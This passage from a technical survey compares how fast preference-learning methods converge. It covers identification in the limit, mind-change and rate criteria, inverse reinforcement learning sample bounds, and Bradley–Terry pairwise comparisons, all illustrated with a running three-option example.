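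Identification by enumeration has all these properties when there are no ties, so it is optimal in Gold's sense. The trouble is that it is optimal for every order of the list. Suppose the person's ranking is ABC, one learner lists ACB first, another lists BAC first, and both list ABC second. The first learner drops ACB only after seeing the person choose B from {B, C}, and the second drops BAC only after seeing the person choose A from {A, B}.

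| Order in which the pairs come up | ACB-first learner is right from | BAC-first learner is right from |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | choice 3 | choice 1 |
| {B, C}, {A, C}, {A, B} | choice 1 | choice 3 |

Each learner converges sooner on one stream, so neither ranks above the other, even for this one person. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If {A, B} comes up a thousand times before {B, C} does, the ACB-first learner is a thousand choices behind.

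Even some bad learners can avoid being beaten under Gold's comparison. Suppose a learner guesses ABC after each of the first million choices it sees, whatever they are, and only then copies the ACB-first learner. The ACB-first learner doesn't beat this ABC-first learner. If the person's ranking is ABC and all three pairs come up within the first million choices, the ABC-first learner is right from the beginning and stays right, whereas the ACB-first learner isn't right until {B, C} comes up.

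A complete ranking of learners requires an assumption about how likely each person and each stream is. Suppose a person's ranking is ABC and pairs come up independently at random. The ACB-first learner then waits 1/q choices on average, where q is the probability of {B, C}. If {B, C} comes up half the time and {A, B} a quarter of the time, the ACB-first learner needs two choices on average and the BAC-first learner needs four. Swapping the two frequencies reverses the ranking of the learners. When a benchmark reports a single winner, the result depends on an assumption of this sort, usually set by the test cases the benchmark happens to include.

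### Mind changes and characteristic samples

A second refinement counts how often the learner changes its guess. *Mind Change Complexity* calls each abandoned conjecture a mind change and notes that the definition of identification sets no limit on their number before convergence. The paper also lets a learner answer "?" before its first real conjecture.

For strict rankings, the slowest sensible learner scores best on the count of mind changes. A learner that answers "?" until only one ranking is left never changes its mind, while a learner that guesses at once may change its guess up to three times as the three pairs come in. Yet the learner that guesses at once never reaches the right answer later, and often reaches it earlier. Schulte found the same conflict between speed and avoiding retractions in the emerald example.

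Mind changes are more informative when ties are possible, because the learner then risks having to retract its answer however long it waits. Suppose the person has taken B rather than C fifty times. She may prefer B, or she may be indifferent and have chosen B by chance every time. The learner has to settle on "B over C" at some point, or it will never identify the people who do prefer B. A single choice of C will then force a mind change. With k options, a learner can keep to k − 1 mind changes if it waits until every pair has come up and then names the ranking with the fewest ties that fits her choices so far, since each change merges at least two levels of the ranking. No learner can guarantee fewer, because the person may behave as if she had no ties until the learner settles, and then reveal one tie at a time.

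For some identifiable collections, no limit can be set in advance on how many times the learner changes its guess. Suppose a learner has to list the dishes that a diner will ever order from an endless menu, and knows that the list is finite. It succeeds by always guessing the dishes she has ordered so far, but it has to change its guess each time she orders a new one.

A limit on how many times a learner changes its hypothesis doesn't limit how long it takes to converge. With three options and possible ties, the learner above changes its hypothesis at most twice, but the second change may come at the tenth choice or the ten-millionth.

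No fixed number of observed choices is enough on every stream, because the same menu may keep coming up for arbitrarily long. One way round this is to count only the observations that matter. A characteristic sample for a learner and a target is a finite set of true observations after which the learner has the right answer, whatever other true observations it sees.

For the ranking ABC, the choices "A from {A, B}" and "B from {B, C}" form a characteristic sample for every learner that only outputs strict rankings consistent with the data. With k options, the sample consists of the k − 1 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. Each comparison is necessary because swapping two neighbours changes only the choice between those two. For ten options, the sample contains 9 of the 45 possible comparisons.

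All these consistent learners need the same nine comparisons, so that number measures how hard the ranking is to convey and can't be used to rank the learners. It is also the number needed by a helpful teacher who already knows the ranking and can pick the right comparisons. If the 45 pairs instead come up at random with equal frequency, it takes about 127 choices on average before all nine have appeared. There is the same gap for approximate targets, where two choices can place the break-even probability between 0.45 and 0.55 if someone knows to offer gambles at exactly those two probabilities.

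### When examples come up at random

Much of the difficulty so far comes from streams in which the one useful menu appears late. Real streams are rarely so unfavourable, and random ones might allow a proper ranking of learners by speed. Kalavasis and colleagues study the random case, where each example comes independently from an unknown distribution that gives every string in the target language a positive probability and every other string zero.

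They borrow their definition of a rate from work on classification. Let R(n) be a function that shrinks to zero as n grows. A learner identifies a collection at rate R if, for every such distribution, there are positive constants C and c such that for every number of examples n

probability of a wrong guess after n examples ≤ C · R(c · n)

The constants may be different for each distribution.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the trivial collections in which no two different languages share a string, a countable collection of languages can be identified at an almost exponential rate if it satisfies Angluin's condition, and at no rate otherwise. More exactly, if the condition holds, then for any function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner achieves the rate e^(−g(n)), and no learner can do better than e^(−n). None of these collections has an intermediate best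 rate, such as 1/n.

The proof of the fast half of the theorem uses a vote. The learner divides its examples into batches, runs one of Gold's successful learners on each batch and takes the answer that at least half of the batches support. Once the batches are large enough, each batch's answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so the chance that the vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of batches. The batch size needed depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner lets the batches grow slowly as data come in. This gives it slightly fewer batches than a fixed size would, so the rate is only almost exponential. For finite collections and for labelled examples, Kalavasis and colleagues obtain an exactly exponential rate.

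For the other half, they build on a 1988 result of Angluin's. They show that if a collection fails her condition, then for every learner there is a distribution on which, with probability at least one third, the learner is wrong infinitely often. If a learner's chance of error settled below one half on every distribution, voting could make that chance fall almost exponentially, and the learner would then make only finitely many errors with probability one. So no learner for such a collection can have a chance of error that settles below one half on every distribution.

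An exponential rate need not be fast, as the running example shows. Suppose the three pairs come up at random, with probability q for {B, C}. If a person's ranking is ABC, the ACB-first learner is wrong until {B, C} first appears, so its probability of error after n choices is (1 − q)ⁿ, at most e^(−qn). This is an exponential rate with C = 1 and c = q.

| Probability of {B, C} | Choices until the chance of error is at most 1% |
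|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

All three rows have the same rate, and only the constant c differs. Since the learner doesn't know q beforehand, it can't use the theorem to work out how many choices it will need. A better analysis couldn't supply the number either, because for any sample size n, there are distributions in which {B, C} comes up with probability 1/(100n), and the learner then has about a 99% chance of still being wrong after n choices.

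The constants also hide differences between learners. If a learner discards 99 of every 100 choices, its c is a hundred times smaller, but its rate is still exponential. A learner that does nothing for the first million choices also keeps its exponential rate, because setting C to e^(1,000,000 · q) makes the bound larger than 1, and so trivially true, while the learner is idle. The dichotomy is a strong theorem about collections of languages, but it ranks learners hardly better than Gold's original criterion does.

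Shafer's course notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021) present the limitations of Gold's definition as a motivation for its successor. Gold's definition was a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner must, with high probability, predict well on examples from the same distribution as its data, but it need not identify the target. This allows a sample size that holds for every distribution. In the running example, a wrong ranking that mispredicts more than one choice in ten has a probability below 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, of fitting 44 random choices. There are five wrong rankings, so the probability that any ranking this inaccurate still fits the data after 44 choices is below 5%, however often each pair comes up.

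The PAC standard is a weaker target. If {B, C} comes up once in a thousand choices, a learner that gets only that pair the wrong way round is nearly perfect by this standard. It can predict well enough what the person will choose next week, but a system that uses it to choose for her will pick the wrong option when A runs out and only B and C are left.

The theorem has a more basic problem when the person makes mistakes. A Boltzmann chooser takes every option with some positive probability, so the set of choices she might make is the same under every reward function. All the reward functions then give the same language in Gold's sense, which leaves nothing to identify. The reward functions differ only in how often she makes each choice. Neither Gold's criterion nor the dichotomy of Kalavasis and colleagues uses frequencies in this way, so their results apply directly only to people who never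 err.

### More guesses and imperfect data

Charikar and colleagues relax the criterion by allowing the learner k guesses at a time. It succeeds if, from some point on, at least one of its guesses is always right. With two guesses about the diner, the learner can always say "she dislikes nothing" and add "she dislikes the first dish on the list that she has not yet eaten". If she dislikes nothing, the first guess is right from the start. If she dislikes exactly one dish, she eventually eats every dish ahead of it on the list, and from then on the second guess is right.

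The learner never finds out which of the two guesses is correct. This may not matter much if the goal is to order for the diner, because the guesses disagree about only one dish and the system can leave it out. It matters more if the goal is to learn her tastes.

If she may dislike up to two dishes, the learner needs three guesses instead of two. Charikar and colleagues prove that k guesses suffice exactly when one can split the collection into k smaller collections, each identifiable with a single guess. Here the three smaller collections are the candidates in which the diner dislikes no dish, one dish or two. For some collections, no finite number of guesses is enough. In ordinary classification, a longer list of answers does not extend what a learner can learn, because the learner can test the answers on new data and keep the best. With only positive examples, this test fails because a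 guess that is too large always passes.

With k guesses, as with one, a collection is identifiable either at an exponential rate or at no rate. The extra guesses change which preferences a learner can identify, but the constants are just as uninformative.

The stream may also be incomplete. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), the learner sees only an infinite part of the target language, and it succeeds if its guess eventually contains everything in that part and nothing outside the target. The paper characterises the collections for which this is possible. For preferences, the learner would have to account for every choice the person makes in the situations she meets, and attribute to her no choice that she would never make. This is a more realistic aim than full identification when the data come from ordinary life, where most menus never come up.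 But it does not recover her preferences about the missing menus, and there is again no bound on how long the learner will take to succeed.

Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop the assumption that the data come from one of the candidates. They measure a candidate's error by the probability that a random example falls outside it, and compare the error of the learner's guess with the lowest error that any candidate in the collection can approach. If some candidate attains this lowest error, some learner's excess error shrinks at an almost exponential rate, even for collections that fail Angluin's condition.

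This version can handle a person who makes mistakes, provided we only want to learn the ranking. Suppose the β = 3 person chooses from each of the three pairs equally often. About 3% of her choices conflict with the ranking ABC, and about 33% conflict with each of the closest alternatives, ACB and BAC. ABC fits best, so a suitable learner settles on it without knowing β, and the probability of error shrinks almost exponentially. The rule is close to the one Chambers and colleagues use for noisy subjects, which picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest choices.

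The result depends on leaving ties out of the list of candidates. An indifferent person might make any choice, so the hypothesis that A, B and C are all tied has an error of zero. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju recognise the general problem that a candidate containing everything fits everything. They also study a stricter goal, in which the learner must find a best-fitting candidate with no smaller best-fitting candidate inside it. They reach an almost exponential rate for this goal too, provided the data can include a tell-tale for one of the best-fitting candidates. But the stricter goal still fails for the β = 3 person. Every choice has a positive probability for her, so the learner selects total indifference, the only candidate with no error.

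A continuum of rewards also causes a problem here. Suppose the learner's list contains only fractions and the true break-even probability is 1/√2, which is not a fraction. Some candidates come arbitrarily close to a perfect fit, but none fits perfectly, so the guarantee of an almost exponential rate no longer applies. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct a collection in which the excess error can shrink more slowly than any given rate when there is no best candidate. The break-even probability is a much easier case. If the gambles are drawn uniformly at random and the person never errs, a learner can pick any fraction consistent with her choices, and its average probability of mispredicting a future choice will shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n.

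## Counting the demonstrations that passive methods need

The learning-theory guarantees don't give the number of choices a learner needs. A model of how the person chooses makes that calculation possible.

Passive methods learn from whatever demonstrations they are given. The main families are feature matching, maximum-entropy methods, Bayesian methods and methods that estimate the whole set of reward functions compatible with the demonstrations. These families have different targets, which explains much of the difference between their published convergence rates.

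### The count for three options

Suppose the learner knows β and counts how often the person picks each option. Under the Boltzmann model, the log ratio of two choice probabilities is β times the gap in reward, so the learner can estimate the gap between A and C as

ln(n_A / n_C) / β

where n_A and n_C are the numbers of times she chose A and C. After n choices, the variance of this estimate is approximately

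(1/p_A + 1/p_C) / (n · β²)

where p_A and p_C are the probabilities of the two choices. The rarer option contributes most of the variance, because a small count has a large relative error. The β² appears because the learner divides the log ratio by β, which also divides its error.

The same formula works for any pair of options. These are the numbers of choices that bring the standard error of each gap down to 0.1:

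| Gap | Choices at β = 1 | Choices at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (true gap 1) | 560 | 250 |
| A and C (true gap 2) | 1,260 | 4,730 |
| B and C (true gap 1) | 1,520 | 4,950 |

The β = 3 person picks C only about 11 times in 4,730 choices, while the β = 1 person picks it about 113 times in 1,260. The learner gets more information from each choice of C when the person is more consistent, but has to wait much longer for one.

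Suppose the learner guesses that a person's favourite option is the one she has chosen most often. At β = 3, this guess is right 95% of the time after a single choice, whereas at β = 1 the learner needs about 15 choices to be right that often.

More consistency helps at first even when estimating the gap between A and C, because someone with β near 0 chooses almost at random. At β = 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 2,900 choices. The number falls to a minimum of about 1,150 at a β of about 1.3, then rises to about 89,000 at β = 5. For large β it grows roughly like exp(β · gap) / β², so the size of the gap matters as much as the consistency.

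### Copying behaviour by matching features

Abbeel and Ng's method needs far fewer demonstrations because it has a weaker goal, which is to find a policy that nearly matches the person's averages on k features, such as minutes of driving and tolls paid. It assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner first averages each feature over the demonstrations. In each round, it finds weights under which the person does better than every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when a mixture of its policies has nearly the same averages as the demonstrations.

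If the averages match, the policy earns the same reward as the person, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore doesn't need to find the weights or assume that the person follows the Boltzmann model, but it does need the right features and a model of the environment to compute policies.

The error of an average over n independent demonstrations is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the difference between the policy's reward and the person's. In the running example, if a system copies the frequencies it has observed, the standard error of its average reward relative to the person's falls below 0.1 after 43 choices at β = 1 and after 6 at β = 3. Estimating the gap between A and C takes far more choices, because a system that rarely picks C loses little reward by lacking an accurate estimate of how bad C is.

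But the copy repeats the person's mistakes. The β = 1 person earns 0.58 per choice on average, when she could earn 1 by always taking A. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2007 method can do better if the learner knows which features are good. It treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the feature weights that make the learner do worst compared with the person, and the learner picks the policy that does best against this opponent. Suppose the features are "took A" and "avoided C", and the learner knows that she values both. Always taking A scores 1 on both features, compared with her 0.67 and 0.91, so it is at least as good as her behaviour whatever weights she gives them.

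The two methods' bounds also depend differently on the number of features, k. Abbeel and Ng measure the mismatch by the ordinary distance between two lists of k averages, and the number of demonstrations in their bound grows like k · ln k / ε² for a permitted loss ε. Syed and Schapire only need the largest error in any single average to be small, so their number grows like ln k / ε². With 100 features, the bounds differ by a factor of about 100. In both bounds, the loss shrinks like 1/√n as the number of demonstrations n grows.

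### The maximum-entropy loss

Many policies can have the same feature averages. Maximum-entropy IRL picks the most random of them, which is a Boltzmann policy for some reward function. The learner therefore gets a reward function as well as a policy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the min-max form of the method. Their model of the person is the one Cao and colleagues use, in which her plans include a bonus for keeping her choices varied. The loss of a candidate reward function is the most that anyone could earn under it, including the bonus, minus the average reward it gives to the demonstrations. A maximisation over policies computes the first part, and the learner then minimises the loss over reward functions. For a single choice from a menu, the loss is

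L(r) = (1/β) · ln Σⱼ exp(β · r(j)) − Σᵢ f(i) · r(i)

where f(i) is the fraction of the time that the person chose option i. Raising r(i) by a small amount changes the loss in proportion to the predicted frequency of option i minus its observed frequency. At the minimum, the two are equal for every option. If she chose A 67 times, B 24 times and C 9 times in a hundred at β = 1, the learner estimates the gap between A and B at 1.03 and the gap between A and C at 2.01.

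In tasks with several steps, the loss has the same form, and at its minimum the predicted feature averages match the observed ones. The loss is also convex, so any local minimum a search finds is a global minimum.

A more familiar alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two methods agree when data are unlimited. They also agree on finite data if the environment has no randomness. In a random environment, chance outcomes in finite data can make them disagree. If a commuter takes a road that is usually fast and gets stuck behind an accident, her delay goes into the feature averages that the min-max method matches, although she didn't choose it. Maximum likelihood uses only her turns, given the junctions she reached, so this kind of luck adds less noise.

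The loss that maximum likelihood minimises may not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-state example in which two reward functions have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the one halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. A search that only moves downhill may therefore miss the reward function with the lowest loss. It is still unknown whether any method can both use the data as well as possible and run in reasonable time when the environment is random.

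### The 1/n rate and its lower bound

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure convergence in two ways. The first is the trajectory divergence, which is the average, over the person's demonstrations, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that her policy and the learned policy give to the whole demonstration. Its excess is how far it exceeds the lowest value that any reward function in the learner's class could reach, and that lowest value is zero if the class contains her reward function. The second measure is the squared error of the estimated reward weights, with errors weighted by how sharply the loss curves at its minimum. The matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature is called the Hessian, and the resulting measure of length is the Hessian norm.

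Their main theorem assumes n independent demonstrations of fixed length, a known environment and β, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d bounded features. It also assumes that different weights lead to different behaviour, although the proof still works if the learner treats weights that lead to the same behaviour as one. Once n is large enough, the squared error in the Hessian norm is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

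d* · ln(1/δ) / n

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n². The bound on the excess trajectory divergence is β times as large. The number d* is the effective dimension, which combines the number of weights with the noise in the feature averages. If the model is right and the environment has no randomness, d* is d/β. Random transitions can raise it, for the same reason that the accident added noise to the commuter's averages.

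If the person doesn't behave as the model assumes, the estimate still converges at this rate, but to the best-fitting reward function in the class.

Earlier bounds on this kind of excess fell only like 1/√n and grew with the square of the number of steps in a demonstration. In favourable cases, the new bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. The improvement comes from a sharper analysis rather than a faster method. Standard statistical theory already predicted that the squared error of such an estimator would eventually fall like 1/n, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version that holds at finite sample sizes.

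They also prove a lower bound. Suppose someone tells the learner roughly what the person's reward weights are, and an adversary then chooses the true weights from a small neighbourhood of that answer. For large enough n, every possible estimator has at least an even chance, for some choice of weights in the neighbourhood, of a squared error of at least

c · d / (β · n)

where c is a positive constant. This matches the upper bound, apart from logarithmic factors, if the environment has no randomness and the model is right. In that setting no cleverer method can improve the rate for every person, so two good methods can differ only in their constants. An additional assumption can help if it is true. Knowing that half the features don't matter, for example, halves d.

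Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the choices and ignores the environment. Like IRL, it has a rate of d/n when the log choice probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising term. IRL needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is simpler than the policy. For example, a commuter's route through a thousand junctions may depend on only two weights, for time and tolls. IRL has to estimate those two weights, while a learner that fits a separate probability at each junction has to estimate at least a thousand probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

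### What the Hessian norm hides

In the running example, the learner has d = 2 numbers to estimate, since adding a constant to all three rewards does not affect the choices. For large n, the average trajectory divergence after n choices is then close to d/(2n) = 1/n for both people. After 10,000 choices it is about 0.0001, so by this measure neither person is faster to learn from. However, the standard error of the gap between A and C is 0.036 for the β = 1 person and 0.069 for the β = 3 person.

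The difference comes from the weights in the Hessian norm. If e(i) is the error in the reward of option i and ē is the average error over her choices, the squared error in this norm is

β · Σᵢ p(i) · (e(i) − ē)²

An error in an option's reward therefore counts in proportion to how often she chooses that option. At β = 3, an error of 1 in B's reward alone gives a squared error of 0.135, and the same error in C's reward gives 0.007. After 1,000 choices, theory predicts an average squared error of about 0.00067. An error of 0.3 in C's reward alone is enough to produce that.

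Bounding the ordinary error requires dividing by the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature in the direction the data constrain least. This eigenvalue is 0.119 at β = 1 and 0.0105 at β = 3. It also affects how many choices a person has to make before the theorem's fast rate holds. By the theorem's formula, the β = 3 person has to make about 34 times as many as the β = 1 person. A global version of the theorem removes this minimum, but its bound has larger constants.

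The same weighting explains why the theorem does not need the assumption, common in earlier work, that the demonstrations visit every state often enough. An error about a rarely visited state has little weight, so the bound can be small even if the learner has learned almost nothing about that state. This is harmless for imitating the person in the same environment, but it matters if the system will later be in that state more often than she was.

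Errors in directions where the Hessian is flat have no weight in the Hessian norm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in this model of the person, these directions are exactly the changes of reward that leave the distribution of demonstrations unchanged, including potential shaping. A learner can therefore have zero error in the Hessian norm and still be wrong about what the person would do during a rail strike.

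### Putting the rates on one scale

If a squared error falls like 1/n, the error itself falls like 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate for squared reward error is therefore the same speed as the 1/√n rate for the error in the gap between A and C. Halving a squared error takes twice as many demonstrations, while halving the error itself takes four times as many. Reducing the standard error of the gap between A and C from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 126,000 choices at β = 1 and 473,000 at β = 3.

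Trajectory divergence is on the squared scale, because when two reward functions are close, it is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them. The loss in average reward from imperfect imitation is in general on the unsquared scale, because it can be proportional to the square root of the divergence. A divergence that falls like 1/n therefore guarantees only that the loss falls like 1/√n, the same rate as feature matching.

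The older 1/√n bounds for maximum-entropy methods have the same form as the bounds for feature matching, but they apply to the excess loss, which scales with the square of the error in the reward weights. They therefore guaranteed only that this error falls like 1/n^(1/4), so halving it could take 16 times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that four times as many are enough.

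If a learner only has to name the person's favourite option, its probability of error falls exponentially, rather than on either of these scales, as long as the favourite is strictly better than the other options. This is why 15 choices can be enough to identify which option the β = 1 person likes best, while estimating the gap between A and C takes more than a thousand.

### Fixing one reward function among many

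When several reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well, a method can converge only if it has a rule for choosing one. Two analyses from 2025 make this rule explicit. Both estimate the person's policy and then work out a reward function from it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities is a compatible reward function if β is 1. In the running example, this gives −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the true rewards shifted by a constant. In a task with several steps, this reward function can also differ from the true rewards by potential shaping. The user therefore supplies a normalisation, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. For example, the user may know that doing nothing has a reward of zero. The method estimates the choice probabilities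 with an ordinary classifier, solves a linear equation for long-run values by regression, and subtracts what the normalisation requires. Its error bound has separate terms for the classifier and the regression.

The estimate converges to the person's reward function only if that function satisfies the normalisation. Otherwise the two differ by potential shaping, which affects predictions of her behaviour in a new environment but not comparisons of policies in the old one.

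The normalisation also affects how fast the method seems to converge. Suppose we want to estimate A's reward with a standard error of 0.1 at β = 3. This takes 250 choices if the normalisation sets B's reward to 0, but 4,730 if it sets C's reward to 0, because A's reward is then measured relative to an option she almost never picks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports experiments in which an earlier method that depends on a single reference action also performed worse when that action was rare. A benchmark that reports the error of individual rewards should therefore use the same normalisation for every method.

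Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to pick one compatible reward function, weighting each state and action by how often they occur in the person's behaviour. They also don't assume that demonstrations are independent. Their data are one long record of behaviour in which each situation depends on the one before, so a thousand consecutive steps may carry less information than a thousand separate ones.

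Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in the estimated policy and then show how much of it carries over to the reward function. Their bounds depend on how rich a class of policies the learner considers. They derive explicit rates for neural networks that approximate smooth value functions, and they prove a lower bound for a family of compatible reward functions in which the shaping is fixed in advance. Their measure of error uses the same weighting as their rule, so it too is barely affected by errors in situations the person seldom meets.

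### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward function, so it can report how uncertain it is instead of settling on one. If β is known and the prior is smooth and doesn't rule out the truth, the spread of the learner's beliefs about a gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, like the standard error above. If Bayesian and maximum-likelihood methods use the same model of the person, their estimates of any gap the data can determine converge to each other as n grows.

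The prior matters before then. Suppose a learner knows that A and B are worth 1 and 0, and has watched the β = 3 person make a hundred choices without picking C. If its prior spreads C's reward evenly between −3 and 0, its average estimate of C is −1.8. If the prior runs from −10 to 0, the estimate is −5.3. After 10,000 choices, including about 24 of C, a learner with either prior would put C near its true value of −1, with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

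With unlimited demonstrations, a Bayesian learner's beliefs narrow to the set of reward functions compatible with the data, but the prior still determines the relative probabilities within that set because the data can't distinguish between its members.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, criticise the most popular prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This prior can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any data, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a person can go to a café that serves one dish or a market that serves two, and only the dishes matter. If each dish's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from that range, the best dish is at the market two times out of three. The learner therefore starts out expecting her to go to the market,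 simply because it has more options.

Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that give each policy the same weight. They also show that a system can plan for a new environment by using the average of the compatible reward functions within a bounded set, and they derive a formula for this average. Using the average is reasonable when nothing else is known about the person, but it doesn't recover the part of her reward function that the demonstrations leave undetermined. More demonstrations from the same environment would therefore bring the system closer to the average, which may be far from what she wants.

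### Estimating every compatible reward function

A learner can also estimate the whole set of reward functions compatible with the demonstrations and leave the choice among them for later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the feasible reward set. They assume that the person never errs, so any action she takes must be optimal, no matter how often she takes it.

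They compare the true set with the estimated one using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the closest one in the other. A small value means the estimate neither misses a compatible reward function by much nor includes one that is far from compatible.

If a person never errs and is never indifferent between options, a single choice of A from the full menu gives the whole feasible set, so convergence takes one demonstration. The set contains every reward function in which neither B nor C has a higher reward than A. In a task with several steps, the difficult part is estimating where each action leads, which the learner must do to know which reward functions make the person's actions optimal.

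That is what Metelli and colleagues count. In their setting the learner can pick any state, action and step, and then observe the next state. Their main results assume that it already knows the person's policy. With S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that some environments require a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³ · S · A / ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S)

to bring the Hausdorff distance below ε with probability 1 − δ. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². Taking equally many samples of every action in every state achieves this order, apart from logarithmic factors. The error again falls like 1/√n, but n now counts experiments on the environment, so nobody can compare it with a number of demonstrations.

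The extra S in the brackets appears because the estimate has to be accurate for every reward function in the set. For one fixed reward function, the learner only needs to know the average value of the next state, but to be accurate for all of them at once, it needs the full distribution over next states.

Bounds that agree in this sense can still differ by a large factor. With 20 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 77,000 samples, while the guarantee for uniform sampling requires tens of billions. The entire difference comes from the logarithmic factors and the constants.

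Metelli and colleagues also find that some common simplifying assumptions make the feasible set unstable. Suppose rewards can depend only on the state, and a person chooses an action that leads to state A slightly more than half the time and to state B otherwise, over an action that leads to each with equal probability. Her choice shows that A is at least as good as B. If the learner estimates the chosen action's probability of leading to A as slightly below one half, it infers the opposite, and the estimated feasible set is far from the true one however small the error. No fixed number of samples can guarantee a good estimate of the set in every such environment, because the true probability may be arbitrarily close to one half.

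Older bounds apply to easier targets. Metelli and colleagues report that earlier work on the feasible set, from 2021 and 2022, compared each set with a single reference reward function from the other. One of these methods, which explores by following trajectories, needs on the order of H⁵ · S · A / ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows faster with H and more slowly with S than their own, but it is for a weaker criterion. The only earlier lower bound they know of, by Komanduru and Honorio, is on the order of S · ln S trajectories. It applies to tasks with two actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and a minimum gap between the best action and the other. The learner only has to identify one reward function from a finite list. For 20 states, the bound is about 60 trajectories times an unspecified constant. The 77,000 samples are for estimating an entire set to within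 0.1, so we can't conclude from the two numbers that the problem has become harder or that the older methods were faster.

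## Counting comparisons, chosen tasks and corrections

Passive methods have to wait for informative behaviour, such as the β = 3 person's rare choices of C. A learner that can ask questions can instead offer the person two options and record which one she picks, set her a revealing task, or act for her and learn from her corrections.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With only two options on offer, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

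P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(i) − r(j)]))

Developers of language models often use it to learn a reward function from people's choices between two responses. If p is the probability that the person picks i, the variance of the estimated gap after n comparisons of i and j is approximately

1 / (n · β² · p · (1 − p))

The product p · (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so for a given β a comparison is most informative when the person is close to indifferent. She is far from indifferent between A and C, which she ranks correctly 88% of the time at β = 1 and 99.75% of the time at β = 3. The table shows how many answers are needed to reduce the standard error of the gap between A and C to 0.1 if β is known.

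| Data | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices from the full menu | 1,260 | 4,730 |
| Choices between A and C | 950 | 4,500 |
| Half between A and B, half between B and C | 2,030 | 980 |
| Full rankings of A, B and C | 590 | 460 |

Taking B off the menu hardly helps with the β = 3 person, because she nearly always picks A anyway. It is better to compare A with B and B with the third option, then add the two gaps, because she makes a mistake about 5% of the time on each of those pairs. This isn't worthwhile for the β = 1 person, because the direct comparison was already informative and adding the two gaps combines their errors.

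A full ranking does well for both people because, after picking A, the person still has to choose between B and C. The usual model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, assumes that she picks the best option by the Boltzmann formula, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of using such rankings. One fits the Plackett–Luce model directly. The other splits each ranking into pairs and treats each pair as a separate comparison, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT. Both converge to the right rewards, but fitting the rankings directly gives lower variance when n is large.

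Zhu and colleagues also bound the error for pairwise comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

so the squared error falls like d/n, as it does for maximum-entropy IRL. The way they measure error also has the same weakness. An error counts only to the extent that it affects the pairs the person has compared. The constant is a problem too, because it grows exponentially with the largest reward the learner allows for. Raising that limit from 2 to 6 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 1,800.

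More data may not help a learner that relies on its estimates for options it has rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a system that recommends the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. In the running example, suppose the learner gets one comparison of B with C and then any number of comparisons of A with B. At β = 1, C wins its only comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best-fitting reward for C is as high as the learner's assumptions allow, and the system keeps recommending C.

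The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each option by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. This rule ranks A above C because A has many comparisons in its favour. The loss then falls at a rate of 1/√n, provided the comparisons cover the best option well.

### Which pairs to compare

When many items each have their own reward, the choice of which pairs to compare matters a great deal. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) represents this choice as a graph in which the items are points and a line joins each compared pair. The graph must be connected. Otherwise the items fall into separate groups, and the answers don't determine how the rewards in one group relate to those in another.

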